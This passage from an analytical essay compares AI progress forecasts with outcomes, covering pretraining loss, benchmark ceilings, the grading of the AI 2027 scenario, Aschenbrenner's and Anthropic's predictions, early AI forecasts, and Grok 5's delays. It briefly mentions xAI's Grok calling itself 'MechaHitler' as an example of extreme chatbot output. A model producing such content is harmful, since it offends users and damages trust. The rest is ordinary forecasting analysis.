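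Their second model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning, with turning points in November 2024 and June 2026. When several technologies multiply and level off one after another, growth slows each time, and it stays exponential only if new technologies keep replacing the old. The model's forecast diverges from METR's exponential after about July 2026. METR's November update found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

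Data that OpenAI published in November 2026 suggest that the base model had not levelled off for good. They concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure, called loss or log-perplexity. For each token in a text, take the probability p that the model gave to the correct one, then average the negative logarithms:

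loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on code from its own codebase that it had held out of training, where a lower loss means better prediction. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, or 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability given to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the break and by about 17% a year after it.

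Nine months after the break, a forecast that extended the old trend would have put the loss about 0.1 above the fitted value, an error equal to more than four and a half years of progress at the old rate.

It is unclear whether the new line will continue. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. Spreading the improvement since the break over those two years as well gives a fall of about 0.06 a year. That is still nearly three times the earlier rate, but the stall had lowered that earlier rate. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI's held-out sample was small.

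Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. It barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, while the models became far more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. The OpenAI data are therefore stronger evidence against a plateau in pretraining than for a sevenfold acceleration in what AI can do.

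### Ceilings and usefulness

Scores bunch together near a benchmark's ceiling, so it helps to think in odds, the number of problems solved for each one failed. If the odds quadruple every year, a score of 50% rises to 80% after one year, 94% after two and 98.5% after three. A three-point difference in score represents about one month of progress at 50%, but four to six months around 94%.

The 2025 forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, only 7 points above the final score of 80.9%, but that gap could represent months of progress. Between o3's 71.7% and the final score, the odds of solving a task rose from 2.5 to 4.2 in about a year. At that pace, reaching 88% would take another 13 months. Progress was faster when measured from the original starting score of 55%, and at that pace it would take about five months.

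The practical ceiling on SWE-bench Verified may also be lower than 100%. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5–10% of the problems are flawed, and models had collectively solved only 87% in its tests. The median forecast was above 87%. On RE-Bench, a few respondents forecast scores above 1.82, the theoretical maximum implied by the survey's background information.

An accurate forecast of a benchmark score may still be a poor guide to how useful AI will be. METR found in March 2026 that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests (METR, *Notes*). Epoch AI similarly argues that RE-Bench's tidy tasks and quick feedback are unlike research on codebases with millions of lines.

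Naam compared the same models on benchmarks and on companies' internal work, and found that 80% horizons converted from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those on Google's. A forecaster could not estimate usefulness by dividing benchmark horizons by a constant factor, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied.

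In 2025, AI revenue grew much faster than forecasters expected, while benchmark scores came in close to the median forecasts. Forecasters can fix a date and forecast revenue directly, or the share of AI-written code changes that maintainers accept. These measures are closer to what planners care about, but most have shorter records than benchmarks, so forecasters have less of a trend to extend.

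## The case for naming both in a detailed scenario

A detailed scenario covers many measures and events, each with its own date, while a level question covers one measure on one date. The AI Futures Project has developed this kind of scenario forecasting furthest. It tried to make *AI 2027* concrete and numerical because it found most claims about the future frustratingly vague.

### Write, wait, compare, adjust

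The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes a method in which forecasters write a concrete account of how they think the future will go, wait, and then check whether events are following it. If events are roughly on track, the forecasters estimate how fast they are moving compared with the scenario and adjust the remaining dates to match.

*AI 2027* is not meant to come true in every detail. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AIs in the scenario develop, because any specific guess is unlikely to be right. A scenario is like a milestone with many parts, so it will almost always fail if every part has to be right. The method is instead to assume that events come in roughly the right order, with roughly the right spacing, and to treat the overall speed as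 unknown.

A planner gets more from a detailed scenario than from a bare claim such as "AGI by 2027", which offers nothing to check until 2027. *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025 and made predictions for that summer, and one outside tracker follows 53 of its predictions. If the dates slip, the planner can still watch for the events in the scenario, such as AI companies automating their own programming before AI speeds up the rest of their research.

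### Calculating the pace multiplier

The pace multiplier is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed the scenario predicted. Suppose that t months have passed since publication, and that AI has reached the level that the scenario gave for s months after publication. Then

m = s / t

and an event that the scenario places k months after publication should arrive after k/m months, if the pace stays the same.

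In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that events forecast for August had essentially all happened by the end of September. Five months of the scenario had taken about six, so the pace multiplier was 5/6, or 0.83. The scenario's takeoff, in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence, takes up all of 2027, starting 21 months after the scenario was published. At that pace, it would begin after about 25 months, in May 2027.

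### The gradings so far

The group graded its own predictions less generously in February 2026. It estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% of the predicted pace and judged most of the qualitative ones to be on pace. At 65%, the takeoff would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029, lasting 18 months instead of 12. The group also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

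| Measure | *AI 2027* | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading US company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Growth of the 80% time horizon | As in the published graph | 0.66 times as fast |
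| Growth of the 80% time horizon | As in the model behind the scenario | 1.04 times as fast |

The two results for the time horizon come from comparing the same data with different curves. The graph that the group shared in April 2025 contained an error, and its curve didn't match the typical output of the group's model. Progress was a third slower than the published curve but slightly faster than a central curve from the model. The central curve is a better test of the model, but the published curve is a better test of the forecast because it was the one readers had. Forecasters who can choose the curve after seeing the data can make their forecast look either too fast or about right.

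Even the group's models differ on what the scenario implies. A central curve from the April 2025 model reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks at the end of 2026. A newer model, set by hand to match the speed of *AI 2027*, reaches about a year, which is about four doublings longer.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) raised the estimate to roughly 70–90%. At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Kokotajlo found it interesting that the result was close to the dates from the group's other methods, but he moved his own forecast only one month earlier because of it.

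Part of the rise from 65% came from a change in which predictions the group graded. The group dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss, and the computing predictions for late 2025. It had good reason to, since old predictions reveal little about current speed. But the two grades cover different predictions, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much AI progress sped up.

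Some of the speed-up was real. *AI 2027* predicted the leading company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion. Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period.

In the latest comparison, in November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that reality was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario on one measure, AI-driven acceleration. They relied on METR's estimate, based on 11 weeks of study, that Anthropic was moving at about twice its historical rate, and on METR's guess that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

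This reversed the February grading, in which AI's effect on the speed of research had been one of the scenario's worst misses. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the group's own estimate, the effect was 17% of what the scenario had predicted. It argued that the overall 65% mainly reflected benchmark scores and data centres, which are less directly related to what AI can do in the real world. Kokotajlo replied that AI companies' revenue, which does reflect real-world use, had since passed the scenario's prediction.

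METR's estimate is also uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR counts other companies' models.

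A rough calculation suggests that whether reality is ahead of *AI 2027* or behind it depends on whether Anthropic is typical of the leading companies. The scenario has AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power. If AI speeds up only the algorithmic half, overall progress becomes about 1.45 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues derive a higher figure, 1.7 times, from METR's estimate. But if progress is only 1.4 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI's contribution is about 1.3 times, which is below the scenario's 1.45.

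### Whether one multiplier can describe a scenario

If the scenario were wrong only about speed, every measure would give about the same multiplier. The February results ranged from far below 0.5 to slightly above 1, so the scenario was also wrong about the spacing of events. The average of such different numbers depends heavily on how it is calculated. The group averaged its categories, which gave 58–66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred the categories because 7 of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power, which it considered less informative than direct measures of capability. That reason is sensible, but the choice changes the dates substantially.

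| Multiplier | Origin | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | Lowest average of categories, February | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 0.65 | Headline figure, February | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.84 | Median of individual predictions, February | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 0.90 | Top of the August range | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 1.04 | Time horizon against the model's curve | December 2026 | November 2027 |

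Some events also came in the wrong order. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws on its own, an ability that the scenario gives to an AI in early 2027. The scenario also has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but that had not happened. Speeding up or slowing down the whole timeline can't correct both errors.

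A multiplier can also change because forecasters revise their estimate of the starting point. After the AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. The trial led the group to lower its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. A member of the group explained that the new estimate for late 2025 was about the same as the old estimate for the start of the year.

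Suppose the scenario had AI making research 10% faster at the start of 2025 and 30% faster at the end. If the group later decides that the true figures were 0% and 10%, AI has only reached the scenario's starting point, so the multiplier is zero, even though the speedup grew half as much as predicted. The member thought this "arguably" made the February grade unfairly harsh.

The SWE-bench prediction has a similar problem, because the multiplier depends on the starting score. The group started from 72%, which matches the score OpenAI had announced for o3 before releasing it. From there, the best score rose 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, a multiplier of about 0.19. From 64%, which Staley gave as the best score when the scenario appeared, it rose 10.5 of the predicted 21 points, a multiplier of 0.5.

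Extending one multiplier through the takeoff is harder to justify. Before the takeoff, progress in the scenario comes mostly from more computing power and human research. During it, AI does most of the research and each improvement speeds up the next. Let a be the multiplier before the takeoff and c the multiplier during it. The takeoff then ends

21/a + 12/c

months after April 2025. With a at 0.65, it ends in June 2029 if c is also 0.65. But it ends in June 2028 if c is 2, and in April 2031 if c is 0.3. A grade based on revenue and benchmarks from 2025 says almost nothing about c, which depends on how strongly AI research feeds back into itself. Kokotajlo in effect used two multipliers in February. He expected coding automation in 2029, two years later than in the scenario, but still thought that the takeoff would last only about a year.

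METR's findings are among the first direct evidence about that feedback, and forecasters have interpreted them differently. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026), unlike Lifland and colleagues, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can shift the dates dramatically.

Another weakness is that the group graded its own scenario, though there is little sign that it graded generously. The LessWrong check gave a higher multiplier than the group did. The qualitative grades are easier to dispute. The group marked one prediction correct while admitting that it was already true at publication. The scenario also predicted no more incidents as extreme as the chatbot scandals of 2023 and 2024, except when users provoked them. When xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the group said it was unclear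 whether this counted. The outside tracker rated 27 of its 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track and 4 as behind, but it rated another 13 as "emerging", a category that leaves a good deal to the grader's judgement.

### How the title year became a median

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the authors' most likely year, but many readers took it for their median. In January 2026, several newspapers, including the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and the *Daily Mirror*, reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their mistakes. The newspapers compared the old most likely year with output from a new model run on median settings, and they attributed that output to Kokotajlo although the settings were Lifland's. Kokotajlo's own median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

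The group bears some responsibility, because it put a year in the title and, as it acknowledges, didn't report its old medians very prominently. One of the scenario's authors wrote in the comments on the LessWrong post *My AI Predictions for 2027* that the scenario had been roughly their 80th-percentile forecast for aggressiveness. That author therefore saw only about a 20% chance of progress at least that fast, and had expected a multiplier below 1 from the start.

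The way the authors wrote the scenario, one period after another, would also tend to make it too fast. If they chose the most likely next development each time, the scenario's length is the sum of the most likely durations of its steps. In the earlier example of ten software tasks, a plan made that way allowed 62 days for work that took 127 on average, a multiplier of 0.49, even though the estimate for every task was correct. A grade of 65% is therefore compatible with good judgement about each step. Readers have reason to discount the dates of any scenario written this way, even before the first grading.

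### Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. The 165-page essay argues that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible" and gives several dated claims along the way, but it isn't a month-by-month scenario. Graders have therefore marked its claims one at a time instead of calculating a pace. A scorecard at the two-year mark gave these verdicts:

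| Claim | Verdict, mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| AI outperforms college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | On track |
| Computing power and algorithms each improve about threefold a year | On track |
| Investment heads towards trillions of dollars | On track, and ahead of forecast |
| Open-source AI fades, giving the US a lasting advantage | Wrong |
| AI does the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Open |
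| The US government starts its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open |
| An intelligence explosion in 2027–2029 | Too early |
| Superintelligence and a decisive military advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

Two of the three successes concern steady growth in investment, computing and algorithms, where the essay comes closest to extending a trend. An earlier audit found that individual models fell within about a factor of three of the essay's line for effective computing power. That line rises tenfold a year, so a factor of three equals about six months of growth. The claims that made the essay famous are still unresolved. Those claims depend on AI research speeding itself up, so the early successes only weakly support them.

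The essay's failed prediction about open-source AI matters because much of its advice assumes that guarding algorithms and models would give the United States a lasting lead. According to the scorecard, Chinese models that anyone can download were three to six months behind the best American ones. A reader who calculated only how fast AI was progressing would miss that error.

Graders can also judge a forecast too early. In March 2026, one called revenue the essay's clearest miss, because Aschenbrenner had expected AI revenue to reach a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the most generous estimate was $60 billion. By July, according to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion. Whether the forecast came true depends on whether Aschenbrenner meant one company's revenue or the combined revenue of several, since Anthropic alone was at about $65 billion in September.

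### Anthropic's "powerful AI" by early 2027

In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most fields, can work on its own for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. Anthropic gave no probability. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, points out that Anthropic wrote "we expect" such systems in a blog post but wrote in its formal submission that they "could emerge as soon as" then. Redwood Research assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%, but put its own estimate at 6% in autumn 2025.

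The claim had no resolution criteria either, so Redwood Research wrote some. Powerful AI would have to be able to do virtually all AI research without human help, virtually all the remote scientific work of any one company in most fields, and most office jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction would be false.

To avoid waiting until then, Redwood Research turned the claim into a scenario. It compressed the timeline of *AI 2027* to about 60% of its length, so that powerful AI would arrive in March 2027. This reverses the pace method by starting from the final date and working out what should happen before it.

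| Date | How much faster research engineers work | Length of engineering task that AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | One day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months |
| December 2026 | AI can do virtually all research engineering | |

Redwood Research itself expected December 2026 to look like the table's row for March. The results are mixed. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic employees, whose median estimate was that the company's newest model had quadrupled their output, well above the 1.8 times in the table. Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower, and METR's trial showed that developers can badly overestimate such gains.

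The pace of research also looks close to the compressed timeline. Redwood Research guessed that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. Lifland and colleagues put the increase in Anthropic's speed from AI at 70%. If both numbers are right, Anthropic's engineers have already passed the checkpoint for September, but Redwood's guess about engineers is more likely to be wrong.

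AI seems far behind on task length. The September checkpoint also required AI to complete 90% of engineering tasks that would take a person a few weeks, but Naam estimated that the 80% horizons for real work at OpenAI and Google were still only minutes long. AI does much better when a program can check the result. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon on such tasks is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. Its author had expected it to be about 4 times as long.

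The prediction remains open until July 2027. Anthropic has already missed one related date. In March 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI to write 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic reported reaching that share in 2026, months late and only for its own code. Amodei hadn't limited the forecast to Anthropic.

### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set goals that named both a capability and a date. It aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called these internal goals and said "we absolutely may be quite wrong" about the dates. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research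 tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Claims that name both a capability and a date don't always fail. Someone who had planned for AI agents to be doing research tasks at OpenAI by autumn 2026 would have been right. But OpenAI set this target itself, worked towards it and judged the result, and each of these affects how much the success proves.

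OpenAI set its own target, so it could pick one it could reach. It knew its research plans and could choose the date to fit them, much as an in-house software team can estimate better than an outside bidder. Reaching the target early would also have counted as success. Both points make the forecast's success less surprising, though the forecast is no less useful to a planner.

OpenAI could also move people and computing power to the project if it fell behind. Outsiders can learn more from a target backed by that effort than from a neutral forecast, because the target reflects what the company intends to do. But it isn't evidence that forecasters without such control can accurately predict both a capability and its date. Even forecasters who have that control can be wrong, as Amodei's forecast about code shows.

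How success is judged matters most, and OpenAI's definition omits how many of the tasks the system must complete and how reliably. For Claude Opus 4.5, the difference between 50% and 80% success equaled more than a year of progress. The terms "well-defined" and "under human direction" also allow people to do the hard parts, such as choosing the question and noticing when the work has gone wrong.

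Suppose that OpenAI had an even chance of meeting the goal by a strict standard. Suppose also that it would announce success 95% of the time if it had met the goal and 30% of the time if it had narrowly missed. After the announcement, the chance that it really met the goal is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 76%.

If an outside judge wrongly declared success only 5% of the time, the chance would be 95%. The 30% is invented, but the calculation shows that even a fairly lenient judge provides some evidence, while a company that would announce success whatever happened provides none.

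A company's incentives can also push its judgement the other way. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and reaching it is a sign of danger rather than an achievement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" a separate threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already met this second threshold.

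OpenAI's 2028 goal is an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision. Like the intern goal, it doesn't specify a success rate. OpenAI could fix this before March 2028 by publishing the kinds of research task it will use and the share the system must complete, and by letting an outside evaluator choose the tasks and grade the results.

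## Whether the software record carries over to AI

Software projects usually finish later than planned, but most forecasts of AI benchmarks since 2021 have been too slow. Lengthening every AI forecast by the average software overrun, about 30%, would have made some of the worst ones worse. For example, Steinhardt's forecasters expected AI to score 50% on the MATH benchmark in 2025, about four years after their contest. AI reached that score in less than a year, and adding 30% would have moved the forecast to late 2026.

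The correction looks more sensible over a longer period, because in its first decades AI ran at least as late as any software project.

### Early forecasts of AI

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, made four predictions for the next ten years in a speech to operations researchers in Pittsburgh, later published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). He predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion, that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, that a computer would write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements.

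The chess prediction took nearly 40 years to come true instead of ten, an overrun of almost 300%. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The music prediction is harder to grade. A computer at the University of Illinois was already composing in 1957, and a judge had told Simon that the result was aesthetically interesting, according to the text reproduced in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). A lenient critic could have called that prediction true when Simon made it. Simon himself judged all four predictions leniently. In an email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

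Luke Muehlhauser (2016), then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, tracked down the original texts of many early forecasts. Several came from the mathematician I. J. Good, who repeatedly changed his predicted date.

| Year | Forecaster | What would arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Good | A really useful artificial brain | 1972 to 1989 |
| 1962 | Good | A machine that causes an explosion in science | 1978 |
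| 1967 | Marvin Minsky | A substantial solution to the problem of AI | Within a generation |
| 1970 | Good | A machine that far surpasses any human intellect | 1984 to 2004 |

Good's third forecast, made eight years after his second, moved his central date from 1978 to 1994, so the expected wait grew from 16 years to 24.

Douglas Hofstadter named this pattern in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). Hofstadter's law holds that a task always takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. He introduced it while discussing computer chess. People had once expected a champion program within ten years, and ten years later they thought it was still more than ten years away. The law is a joke, since following it literally would postpone every date forever, but it shows a real problem with corrections. Adding 30% to a forecast helps only if the forecaster's first guess doesn't change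 and the true overrun is near 30%.

Some of the best-known examples of early optimism are unreliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he vehemently denied having said it. Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but Muehlhauser points out that Simon also expected people to keep many jobs where they had a comparative advantage. A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is a better guide to ordinary opinion. In that survey, 27% expected adult human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. By 2022 the first two groups, more than half the sample, had turned out to be too optimistic, as Good had.

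Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), the largest review of such forecasts, analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The most common answer was 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when the forecast was made. One explanation is that such a date makes current work seem important but is unlikely to be proved wrong during the forecaster's career.

The paper also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that this finding came from a mistake. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column recording how each person reached a prediction as a record of who was an expert, and both agreed. The clustering mostly remains after the correction. In Armstrong's recount, 36% of the predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 54% among researchers working on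 general AI and 27% among other AI researchers.

Fifteen of the 95 predictions had already failed by 2012, all because human-level AI had not arrived by the predicted date. No prediction can be shown to be too late until human-level AI exists. If it arrives in 2030, every prediction of a later year will have been too late. The list therefore can't establish that AI forecasters are optimists, and milestones that AI has already reached are a fairer test.

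### Errors the two fields share

Forecasters in both fields tend to be too sure, whichever way they err. Good's 1959 estimate for a machine nobody knew how to build was 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", a narrower range than the factor of four in each direction that Boehm's funnel allowed at the start of an ordinary software project. In the 2025 survey, only 58% of the 80% intervals for AI revenue contained the outcome, a hit rate within the usual range for software estimates. The survey's benchmark intervals did much better, so overconfidence is common in AI forecasting but not inevitable.

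John McCarthy, another founder of the field, by contrast guessed in 1977 that human-level AI would take "five to 500 years". His range will probably prove correct, but it is too wide to plan with. The software managers who preferred the developer with the narrow range would presumably also have preferred Good's forecast to McCarthy's. AI forecasters face much the same pressure as programmers to name a usable date.

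Wording also affects the answers in both fields. Software estimates shift towards the amount of work the customer expects. AI Impacts notes, from about 20 surveys, that people give earlier dates for human-level AI when asked for the year in which it becomes, say, 50% likely than when asked how likely it is by a given year. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing shifts the dates by 10 to 15 years for a single definition of AI. An outdated number can also pull answers towards it, as the old revenue figure in the 2025 survey probably did.

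Unclear scope also affects both software and AI forecasts. The problem is worse for AI forecasters because they have no equivalent of a software client who can look at a prototype and say what is missing.

None of these shared problems implies that AI capabilities will arrive later than forecast. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen stress that overoptimistic time predictions need not come from an optimistic disposition. Much of the lateness in software comes from circumstances such as competition for contracts, and the direction of error can change if those circumstances do.

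### One team and many teams

Any slow task can delay a software project, because the project isn't finished until every necessary task is done. But a field reaches a capability as soon as one team does, so the arrival date depends only on the fastest team.

Imagine five AI companies that all promise the same capability in 20 months. Each typically overruns by 30%, which makes the median 26 months, and each has the factor-of-two spread seen in software task records. On a lognormal curve, any one company has about a 65% chance of being late. The time until someone delivers is much shorter:

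| Situation | Median wait |
|---|---|
| One company alone | 26 months |
| First of five, with independent delays | 12 months |
| First of four, with independent delays | 13 months |
| First of five, with half the variation common to all | 15 months |

Every company has been too optimistic about itself, yet the capability still arrives well before the promised date. If one of the five gives up, the capability arrives about a month later. The fourth row is closer to reality than the second, because AI companies buy the same chips and learn from the same research. A chip shortage or a new law could delay all of them at once.

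Armstrong and Sotala distinguished "grind", or progress through hard work and money, from insight, and thought grind much easier to forecast. Their main example of grind was Moore's law, where the efforts of many engineers average out to fairly steady growth in computing. Their example of insight was the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and they thought nobody could predict when it would come. AI helped to prove it in November 2026, so grind by machines may now produce some of what they counted as insight. In a companion study on timelines, Muehlhauser (2016) adds that capabilities are probably easier to forecast than the technical solutions behind them, because the economic incentives are to achieve the capability, whatever the method. There may be several ways to achieve it, and a forecaster doesn't have to know which one will work.

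Competition explains why one company's schedule is a poor guide to the field, but it can't explain why outside forecasters predicted progress that was too slow. They were forecasting the best score of any team, and past records already reflected the competition.

Incentives may explain part of it, since a tournament participant has no contract to win by naming an early date. The history of the field may explain more. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because they remembered how the early forecasts had failed. AI researchers had in effect already moved their own forecasts later to correct for those failures. A forecaster who did the same in 2022 would have predicted dates that were too late. This explanation fits the record, but so does the simpler one that progress sped up and surprised almost everybody.

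### Grok 5 and the frontier

If this argument is right, launch dates for individual AI products should slip, as they do for other software, even while the field moves faster than forecasters expect. Grok 5, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, provides a 16-month comparison.

In August 2025 Musk wrote that Grok 5 would be released before the end of the year and be "crushingly good", as Deccan Chronicle's *Grok 4 Is Smarter Than GPT-5* reported. In November he told an investment conference that it would come in early 2026 and be the smartest AI in the world "by a significant margin", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. By about September 2026 the release target was the end of that year, according to *Grok's Roadmap*, a blog post by the vendor Basenor. On 10 November Musk suggested that it would take another two or three months.

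| Musk's date as of | Expected release | Longest wait implied |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | By the end of 2025 | 5 months |
| November 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | 4.5 months |
| About September 2026 | By the end of 2026 | 4 months |
| 10 November 2026 | Two or three months later | 3 months |

For 15 months, Grok 5 was always expected within about five months. *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, confirms that xAI still hadn't released it on 7 December 2026. By then, the wait was more than three times as long as Musk first predicted.

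The causes are common in software projects. The scope grew. In August 2026, Musk said he planned to train the model on all the data SpaceX had produced in 25 years. Engineers also spent six to eight months rewriting the training software from scratch. It was also unclear which model Musk was forecasting. In April, xAI was training seven models, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, and Musk didn't say which would become Grok 5.

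Musk's claim also specified a capability level, and the delay made that level harder to reach. The bar for "the smartest AI in the world" rises as rivals release better models, so a model that would have met it in early 2026 might not meet it a year later.

Grok 4.5, a smaller model, was also late. In April 2026 Musk scheduled it for about the end of May, according to BestHub, a weak source. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) gave a new target of mid-June for the public release. Prokerala's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) reported that on 28 June the model had only just entered private testing at those companies. The original plan had allowed about six weeks, and the model was at least a month late.

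AI capabilities kept advancing while both models were delayed. Between November 2025, the month of Musk's second date for Grok 5, and May 2026, the best 80% time horizon that METR had published grew nearly sevenfold. Being wrong about Grok 5 therefore had little effect on the accuracy of a forecast about the best model from any company.

xAI's delay may even have helped a competitor. 凤凰网 cites a SpaceX filing which shows that the data centre training Grok 5 also supplies computing power to Anthropic, under agreements covering about 325,000 Nvidia chips. In a software project, idle equipment is a cost of delay. In a field with many teams, someone else can use it.

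Both delayed models came from one company, whose owner is known for ambitious dates, so they are weak evidence of how long a typical delay is. OpenAI announced its research intern in the month it had planned, though it had also defined what counted as one. In a broader review, Todd found that AI company leaders took one to three times as long as they had said to deliver what they promised. Company leaders have tended to predict progress too early, while outside forecasters have tended to predict it too late, even for the same period. The leaders are somewhat like bidders, as Musk was when he gave investors a date.

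### The direction of error in other technologies

The 2022 tournament is another test of whether forecasters consistently err in one direction, because the same people answered questions about several technologies. On four measures of AI progress, including the Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, and experts assigned 24.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups had overestimated progress in climate technology.

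| Measure for 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air in a year | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

Hydrogen cost about 1.7 times what the superforecasters predicted and 2.1 times what the experts predicted. The carbon capture forecasts were too high by factors of 32 and 60. Adjusting every forecast toward slower progress would have made these forecasts more accurate but the AI forecasts less accurate.

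In both fields, the superforecasters expected less change than the experts. This made them more accurate than the experts on hydrogen and carbon capture, and less accurate on AI. A general habit of expecting modest change would produce all of these results, and whether it made a forecast too slow or too fast depended on the technology. The tournament therefore gives little support to the idea that some forecasters are optimists about technology and others pessimists.

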